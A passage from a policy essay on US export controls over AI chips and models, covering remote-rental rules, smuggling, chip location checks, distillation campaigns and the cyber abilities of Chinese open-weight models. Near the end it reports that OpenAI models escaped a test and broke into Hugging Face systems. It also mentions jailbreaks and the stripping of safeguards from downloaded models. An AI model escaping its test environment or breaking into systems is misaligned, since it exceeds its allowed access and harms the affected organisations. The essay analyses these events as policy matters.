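5. The buyer remains under the rules after delivery. If it had planned to serve Malaysian banks and later switched to the Chinese developer, that change could itself require a licence.

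The factory also has to know whose design it is manufacturing. In 2024 TSMC found that a chip it had made for another customer matched one inside a processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then set out checks for chip factories and packaging companies, which must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is based in a country subject to a licence requirement.

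China disputes this authority, but a Taiwanese manufacturer has strong reasons to comply, because it needs American equipment and sells mostly to American customers.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials consider licence applications case by case. News reports often described the rule more broadly, as stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad.

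Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total of more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, gives the equivalent as 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Operators must add up the computing at data centres that are networked to work as a single unit, so splitting a cluster between two connected buildings does not avoid the requirement.

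A data centre that already served such customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the chips might be diverted. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly.

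The two requirements work separately, as these invented examples show. They assume that no other restriction applies.

| Destination and use of the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company's data centre, serving only Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American company's data centre in Malaysia, serving only Malaysian customers | No, if the exporter reports the shipment |
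| The same American data centre, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese data centre, renting 500 H100s to a Chinese developer | No, because this is below the threshold |
| A Japanese data centre, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese data centre, using 1,000 H100s for a Chinese shop's recommendations | No, because of the exemption |

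Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must all investigate their customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. But a developer can rent through a company that hides who owns it, and a supplier that makes reasonable checks may not find out.

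The rule itself has gaps. A developer could rent slightly less than the threshold at each of several unconnected sites. That would make it harder to train one very large model, but the developer could still run experiments, generate training data or serve customers. The exemption for recommendation systems could also be hard to police where a Chinese company both runs a social media service and develops AI models. The licence requirement applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it appears not to cover chips rented from data centres inside the United States.

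The US government can penalise other governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences or downgrade its status in the export control system. These threats resemble the trade penalties in a climate club. They may work better on Malaysia or Singapore, which want American chips and customers, than on China.

The United States has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips going to China with case-by-case review. Conditions published in the Federal Register cap total shipments of such a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold to users in the United States. If Americans bought 200,000 of a chip as powerful as the H100, Chinese customers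 could receive up to 100,000. That is more than 130 times as many as the November threshold allows at one site without a licence. Officials would still have to approve the sales, and the buyers would have to screen for unauthorised remote users.

In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without individual licences. It linked the change to a 2025 AI cooperation framework between the United States and the UAE. Like the easier licensing that neutral countries received during the Cold War, this access gives the UAE something to lose if it lets chips leak.

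### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In 2025, researchers at the think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Depending on where in that range the true number falls, smugglers supplied anything from enough chips for a few large clusters to a substantial part of China's AI computing.

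Prosecutions confirm that individual schemes can be large. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case in which traders had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A Texas businessman and his firm pleaded guilty. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million, which had gone on to Malaysia. Because the charge was fraud, Singapore did not need to enforce American export law.

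The best-known suspected intermediary is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips.

A headline accompanying The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links the two Huangs' relationship to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. American law allowed some sales to China and some Chinese use of chips abroad, so that figure is not an estimate of smuggling.

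The White House has accused Moonshot of both buying and renting restricted chips. After the company released its Kimi K3 model, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that Kratsios published no evidence. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot answered its requests for comment. Huang, who was still running Nvidia at the time, praised open models such as Kimi and urged the United States to embrace them, arguing that excluding China would push it to build its own technology.

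Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken American export rules, but buying servers and renting them raise different legal questions. Since November 2023, sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries have required a licence, even when the subsidiaries operate outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 that confirmed this after companies became unsure whether the requirement still applied. If Moonshot's subsidiary bought the servers in Thailand, the supplier would have needed a licence.

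Foreign developers could usually avoid that requirement by renting computing power. The American agency concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully use chips in a Thai data centre even if it could not have bought those chips. In the new rule, the agency takes a stricter view of some past arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about them "contestable".

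The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces all this with modest resources. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 financial year and about $235 million for 2026, for all export controls. The bureau had fewer than 600 staff in 2025, and CNAS found that one export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia. An officer can count chips in a data centre, but finding out who is using them remotely requires customer records and someone who can interpret them.

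The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau, with writing the November rule. Their involvement suggests political support for enforcement, but it does not add inspectors.

Governments and companies in the region have started to react. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Malaysia plans to alert data centres about companies on American blacklists, and that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Either the loss of Chinese customers or new supply could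 have caused the drop.

### The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

Overseas chips seem to have mattered a great deal to Chinese developers. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia processors abroad were decisive in Moonshot's development of Kimi K3. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to The Business Times, people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Cornelißen calculates that its next major model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027.

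Z.ai is already behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to improved defences against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These reports concern two separate controls, and only one of the delays has happened.

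| Delay | Reported cause | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November release | Partly the defences against distillation | Has happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | The new limits on rented computing | Possible |
| Moonshot's release interval doubles or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | Possible |

The November rule can have caused little of the first delay, because it took effect on 19 November and gave existing data centres 90 days to apply for licences. Moonshot's estimate is for a complete loss of access, which is more severe than a licence requirement with a threshold. All the figures also come from unnamed people, and a company that wants Washington to ease the controls or Beijing to help has a reason to stress the damage.

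Limits on access to American models and limits on renting chips probably reinforce each other. Distillation helps a developer reach the same ability with less computing, so a company that loses access to American models needs more chips just when they become harder to rent. But it can also look for other models to copy. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot did this after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

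Each extra month between releases would add half a month to the average lag if new models still came out equally far behind the leaders. Suppose that every Moonshot model is six months behind when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows from six months to 12 before the next model arrives, and averages nine. With a release every 12 months, it grows from six to 18 and averages 12. The lag would grow further if each new model also came out further behind.

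Defenders would also gain less from a slowdown at Moonshot if another developer published an equally good model in the meantime. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, Z.ai has a partial substitute for the larger model it could not finish on time.

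### Chinese processors

China can also reduce its dependence by making more of its own chips. Z.ai has a data centre that runs only Chinese processors, according to The Next Web. This is evidence that a leading developer can use Chinese chips, but it does not show how much of Z.ai's training they can support.

Chinese chip production has been limited in both volume and quality. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they need more steps to print small circuits and throw away more faulty chips. They are also short of fast memory. Output has probably grown since June 2025, and Chinese manufacturers benefit from customers who can't rely on American supply.

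Huang's argument that controls encourage this industry is plausible, since a protected market attracts investment. But China had been trying to build its own chip industry long before the first American controls on AI chips in October 2022, and would have had reasons to continue without them. The controls can gain time while Chinese factories catch up, but they also make Chinese developers more willing to help those factories.

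### How fast a fixed threshold loses its force

A threshold of 12 million TPP limits the speed of the hardware but leaves developers free to run it for as long as they like. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China with slower connections between chips. That work would take about five months on 758 similar processors. A cluster just below the November threshold could therefore train a model that was among the best open-weight models two years ago.

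Better training methods let the same cluster do more each year. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If the halving time is *h* months, the need after *t* months is

computing needed = computing needed today × 2^(−t/h)

If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A cluster at the threshold could then do what about 17,000 H100s can do today. To keep today's level of ability equally out of reach, the government would have to lower the threshold to about 34 H100s, or roughly four servers.

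| Computing needed halves every | Fall over three years | Today's equivalent of a cluster at the threshold | Threshold that would keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | 4,500 H100s | 128 H100s |
| 8 months | 23 times | 17,000 H100s | 34 H100s |
| 5 months | 147 times | 111,000 H100s | 5 H100s |

Epoch AI's 2025 work, based on benchmark scores, found a somewhat faster fall than the 2024 study, so the middle row may be too slow. But it may also be too fast, because the 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict text, not how well they find flaws in software. Some improvements also help mainly in very large training runs, so a small cluster may benefit less than average.

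The threshold becomes less effective at keeping developers from a fixed ability, such as writing a working exploit for a browser. It loses less of its effect in keeping them behind the leading developers, who benefit from the same methods and have far more chips. A control could therefore keep Chinese developers behind the best American models for years while delaying their arrival at any given level of danger by only months.

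Newer hardware also makes the threshold harder to police. A company needs about 95 eight-chip servers to reach it with H100s but only about 42 with B200s, and fewer servers are easier to hide in a large building. Officials could lower the threshold as methods improve, but if they lowered it to 34 H100s, they would be collecting paperwork on ordinary businesses and university laboratories with the same few inspectors.

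### Checks built into the chips

Hardware could do some of the inspectors' work. A bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, proposed location checks for exported advanced chips. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

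greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the practical limit is closer to 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer without copying the key or breaking the chip's security. Several servers in different places can narrow down where the chip is.

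This method would help find chips sold to Malaysia and then moved to Beijing, but it would not distinguish a data centre in Johor from one in nearby Singapore. An owner could also disconnect the chip from the internet, so the method is most useful if missing several checks disables the chip or counts against the buyer's next licence. It would apply mainly to new chips, or to older ones whose owners installed the necessary software.

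Location checks don't detect remote rental, because a chip that a Chinese developer rents remotely is still where its owner said it would be. To find the developer, officials would need to know who controls the account and how much computing it uses. A chip could be built to keep a protected record of its activity, or to work in a large cluster only with permission. But training a language model can look much like other heavy computing, and a developer could divide the work between accounts. More detailed monitoring would also expose legitimate customers' secrets.

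Nvidia opposed compulsory controls in 2025, arguing that hackers could target a built-in way to disable chips. That July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia said they did not. Buyers who believe that a foreign government can watch or disable their chips have another reason to choose Chinese chips, even if those are slower.

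## What can be enforced once a model can be used or copied abroad?

Chip controls restrict developers before they train a model. Once a model exists, a government can try to control who uses it or limit what people do with copies of it. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep two models from every foreigner, and Anthropic complied the same day. American officials could not give such an order to Z.ai or Moonshot, which published the weights of competing models that summer. Other governments can still pressure the businesses that distribute or run a published model, but they cannot recall the copies.

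### The order of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that certain transactions now need an export licence. The government can send such a letter without publishing a rule or inviting comments. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, but kept its other models running.

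Accounts of the reason differ. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that officials believed someone had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it, but that the letter gave no details. According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Reuters obtained the letter and reported a concern that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

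Both concerns could be real, since a jailbreak would give a foreign intelligence service help that the safeguards are meant to block. But neither fits the order well, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence doesn't justify locking out a Canadian engineer at Anthropic.

The Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to release the models to certain trusted partners. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Nobody has published evidence that the order prevented an attack.

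### Is access to a model an export?

Before the order, the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of it.

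Under American law, sending controlled software abroad is an export, and so is revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. A person who uses Fable 5 receives text from a model running in a data centre, but not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had long accepted that renting out computing was not an export, and hosted access to a model looks similar.

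The US government could justify restricting foreigners' use of an AI model in two ways. First, a model's reply can itself contain controlled technology, such as the know-how for writing intrusion software. That would justify restricting particular replies, but hardly a ban on foreigners using the model for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. The second, stronger justification is that US rules already restrict services that support military intelligence in China, Russia and some other countries, even if nothing is exported. Such a rule could justify cutting off suspected intelligence users, but it would not by itself cover every foreign customer.

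The government withdrew its order without settling whether access to a hosted model is an export. If it is not, Washington may need a new law before it can control hosted models this way. If it is, any American developer might have to check its users' citizenship whenever the government sends it a letter.

### The models that stayed available

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American order, and advertised access without borders. SecureWorld's *Alert* (2026) describes it as a model of 744 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. CAISI (2026) dates the release of the weights to 16 June. Z.ai cannot have trained a model of that size overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the release.

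GLM-5.2 came closer to the withdrawn models on some tasks than on others. SecureWorld cites tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 detected flaws roughly as well as Claude Mythos. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a similar result from another company, Graphistry. CAISI tested a wider range of cyber skills and put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Attackers also need to turn flaws into working attacks, and GLM-5.2 was much weaker at that.

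Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between the two dates. The institutes tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, up to running code of the attacker's choice on the target. They also tested K3 on the 32-step simulated company network that UK AISI had used for GLM-5.2.

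| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited far enough to run the attacker's code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would get less from them. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for attackers, so the single complete attack shows only that the model can break into small, badly protected networks.

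Independent testing gives a similar ranking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, though Kimi K3 solved nothing in the company's hardest set. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

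The June order therefore withheld the ability to carry an exploit through to the end, which no downloadable model then offered. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download from November, roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. So even if the order had stayed in force and nobody had evaded it, foreigners would have gained a rough equivalent after about five months.

### Learning from another model's answers

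A foreign developer can use a hosted model to improve its own without ever seeing the weights. Distillation typically works like this:

1. The developer collects a large number of difficult tasks, such as programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.
2. It sends them to the hosted model and stores the answers, along with as much of the model's reasoning as it can get.
3. It throws out the answers that fail the checks.
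4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers when given the same tasks.

A model distilled from a hosted model's answers learns only what those answers reveal. If the hosted model refuses to write exploits, the new model will learn programming much better than hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than the American models. But refusals probably don't offer lasting protection. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer with a good programming model can add much of the missing cyber ability in its own post-training.

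Distillation is hard to spot when the developer spreads its questions across many accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of answers and that each answer runs to 10,000 tokens, so it needs 200,000 answers. If it used 500 accounts for a month, each would receive about 13 answers a day, no more than a busy programmer might ask for. At $50 per million tokens, all the answers would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

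In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) described how Chinese companies do this. The US agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on users in China, and their software switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

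Developers can obtain some of the material without deception. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American firms are also helping to supply the data Chinese developers train on.

### The accusation against Moonshot

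In April 2026 the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing China and other foreign actors of organised distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On 22 July he named Moonshot, claiming it had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist.

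Moonshot did not answer The Next Web's request for comment. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a translation published by the research centre CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Beijing also called the threatened penalties "technological bullying", DW reports.

Kratsios gave no evidence in July. The September advisory adds some support, because in it three agencies state that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. But they do not state how much data it extracted or how much the data helped. At least one list in the advisory also cannot be right as written, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025, and those two models came out in August and September 2025.

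Moonshot would have had limited time to collect answers from Fable 5, because most customers had no access to the model from 12 to 30 June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It must have collected nearly all the answers before the shutdown or in the two weeks or so after it. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources Moonshot put into it. She and the agencies could both be right, since answers from a stronger model are of little use to a company that can't train a large model well.

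The threat of sanctions came five days before Moonshot released the weights. Bessent's complaint was about theft, not publication, and Moonshot kept to its schedule. The last chance to prevent publication is between a model's announcement and its release, which was 11 days for Kimi K3 and about 14 for GLM-5.3. To use that time, a government needs to have already decided what it will demand and what it will do if the company refuses.

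### What Washington has done since

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what American companies could send it, but would not forbid anyone from downloading Kimi. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration had previously considered listing Chinese AI developers, and quotes Bessent's promise that sanctions and listings "will be on the table" when distillation becomes theft.

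The Bureau of Industry and Security opened a formal investigation of Chinese companies' access to chips, but Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an official described talk of listing Moonshot as preliminary. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had listed no one over distillation by mid-October. Congress had not passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The House committees again recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction in their November report.

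One reason for the delay is that listings hurt people other than their targets. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* reports that the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China, and suggests that American companies using cheap Chinese models would have objected. As in Barrett's account of treaties, governments hesitate to impose penalties that would also harm them or their own companies.

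The United States put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, and the company has since released GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4. The listing may have slowed these models by making chips and other supplies harder to get, but it did not prevent their release or lead Z.ai to keep their weights private.

### What developers can do for themselves

American developers can refuse service under their own terms of use without waiting for a listing. The three agencies recommend that developers watch for subscriptions used far more heavily than one person could manage, and for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since each may see only a small part of a campaign spread over many accounts.

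A more aggressive recommendation is to slightly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Distillers try to catch this by checking the quality of the answers they receive. An innocent customer mistaken for a distiller might build software on a deliberately weakened answer and never learn why it failed.

In October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", a feature that prevents users from editing a conversation's history. According to Zhou, this makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning in an organised way. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models.

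One person familiar with Z.ai blamed such defences for part of the delay to GLM-5.5, so they may already have had an effect. But a distiller, like an attacker looking for a supplier, needs only one strong model that will answer, and Moonshot reportedly found replacements at Google and Meta. The defences work best if all the leading developers adopt them together, but they cannot protect models that are already free to download.

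### After the weights are out

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The possible chokepoints are the developer, the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that run them, the businesses that use them and the people who keep copies.

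A penalty on the developer comes too late for a model that is already published, but it can affect the next one. It can cut the company off from chips and suppliers, and financial sanctions could also deprive it of American customers and investors. A narrow demand would be most useful. A company might agree to hold back weights for longer, or to let outside defenders test a model first, if refusing would hurt it more than waiting. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks without any such threat, which suggests that a longer delay is at least negotiable. A general demand to stop publishing would conflict with China's policy, since the House committees report that its State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

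*Hosting sites* such as Hugging Face, where many people download weights, are easy targets for enforcement. Hugging Face is an American company, and a government order could make it take a model down. But the files would still be on Chinese sites and on the computers of everyone who had already downloaded them. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 744 gigabytes, so anyone with a gigabit connection could copy it in about 100 minutes and keep it on a single hard drive. A takedown might deter casual users, but it would be most effective if every major site acted before anyone downloaded the model.

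The legal basis for taking down published weights is also doubtful. American export rules generally exclude published software and technology. In January 2025 the government planned to require licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, with an exemption for published weights, but it dropped the plan that May. Sanctions law exempts informational materials, and a court might decide that published weights qualify.

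*Cloud providers* are probably the most useful of the five targets. Few people own hardware that can run the largest models at full speed. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which is enough for GLM-5.2 compressed to half a byte per parameter but not at a full byte. Most users rent because such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A provider can ask renters who they are, keep records and close accounts after an attack. If it also offers the model as a ready-made service, it can add safeguards and look for patterns of misuse, much as Anthropic did in 2025.

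Blocking access to rented servers would be an obstacle for small criminal groups, but a state can use its own servers, and well-organised criminals can rent from a provider in another country or steal someone else's account. A provider that rents out bare machines may also not know which model a customer is running, and requiring it to check would mean inspecting every customer's private work.

For *business users*, the usual proposals are bans on government purchases and requirements to disclose which models a company runs. The House committees found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, and that much of this use is hard to trace because developers adapt and rename the models. The United States set a precedent for a wider ban in 2024, when it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and from sending updates to existing customers,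 which soon made the product useless. A similar ban would not disable a downloaded AI model, which keeps working without contact with its maker.

Bans on business use can reduce dependence on a foreign supplier and protect companies from hidden faults in a model, but they do not stop attackers, who will ignore them. They also cost the developer little revenue as long as it gives its models away. That may be changing, as the House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Bans would cost these developers more as their foreign earnings grow.

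Enforcement can achieve almost nothing against an *individual copy* until someone misuses it. The House committees estimate that a person can strip the safeguards from a model such as GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. After that, a government is dealing with ordinary crime, which is harder to pursue when the criminal lives abroad. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The police could look for the attacker and the banks could repair their systems, but no action against DeepSeek would have taken the model away from anyone.

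### Trust, defenders and demand

Critics of the June order say it did more damage to the United States than to its rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that it showed foreign governments and companies that their access to American AI can be cut off overnight. Within days, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promised customers leading performance without the risk of export controls, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers around the world to consider open-weight models.

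These reactions show that competitors saw a selling point, but they are weaker evidence that customers left. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models' share of its traffic rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the order. The House committees attribute the demand for Chinese models mainly to their low price, good performance and ease of modification. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they are not typical of large companies with long contracts.

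Even if few customers left at once, the complaint about trust has merit because the order treated allies and adversaries alike. The order's defenders can reply that this was a design flaw. Anthropic had to shut everyone out because it could not sort its users at a few hours' notice. A developer that checks its customers in advance could close only selected accounts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software. The trusted-partner arrangement made before the order ended was a late move toward this kind of selective access.

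Defenders lost access in June too, while attackers could download GLM-5.2 within days. Defenders may also need open-weight models. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off. A company that runs its own copy can examine an attack without sending sensitive data to an outside supplier, and no government can switch the copy off. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but acknowledge that its abilities can also help defenders.

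This is a good argument against cutting off defenders or banning the use of open-weight models, but a weaker one against every restriction on access. In July the best American models completed about 20 of the 41 Chrome exploits and Kimi K3 completed none, so defenders who could use the American models had abilities that no downloadable model yet offered. Giving vetted defenders access while denying it to likely attackers, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, preserves that advantage. Large organisations that can pass the vetting benefit most, and a small hospital abroad may have to rely on free models.

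Graylin and Rosenwasser would rather keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. But open access also lets foreign developers distill those models by training their own on the answers, which Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, regards as freeriding. Each answer a foreign developer gets from a leading model may help it build the free competitor that the critics expect customers to choose. Closing accounts that show signs of distillation raises that developer's costs without turning away ordinary foreign customers, so it is easier to defend than a ban based on nationality.

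According to an essay in Just Security, controls on chip-making equipment still impose real costs and delays, but they probably cannot contain a technology that people on every continent are releasing, adapting and combining.

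## Who could enforce limits on everyone else?

American penalties have made work harder for Chinese AI developers but have not persuaded them to keep their models' weights private. Binding every capable country would take an enforcer with more reach. The United States could press harder on its own or act jointly with China, or a larger coalition could sign a treaty and enforce it against countries that stay out. The Cold War offers a precedent for joint action by two rivals, though that may sound like the least likely of the three.

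### Why two enemies policed the bomb together

The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to stop other countries, including some of their own allies, from getting nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) describes the result as part cartel and part bargain. Like firms in a cartel, the superpowers coerced countries that refused to comply. Coercion uses up money and goodwill, so they could sustain it only because most countries complied voluntarily under the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

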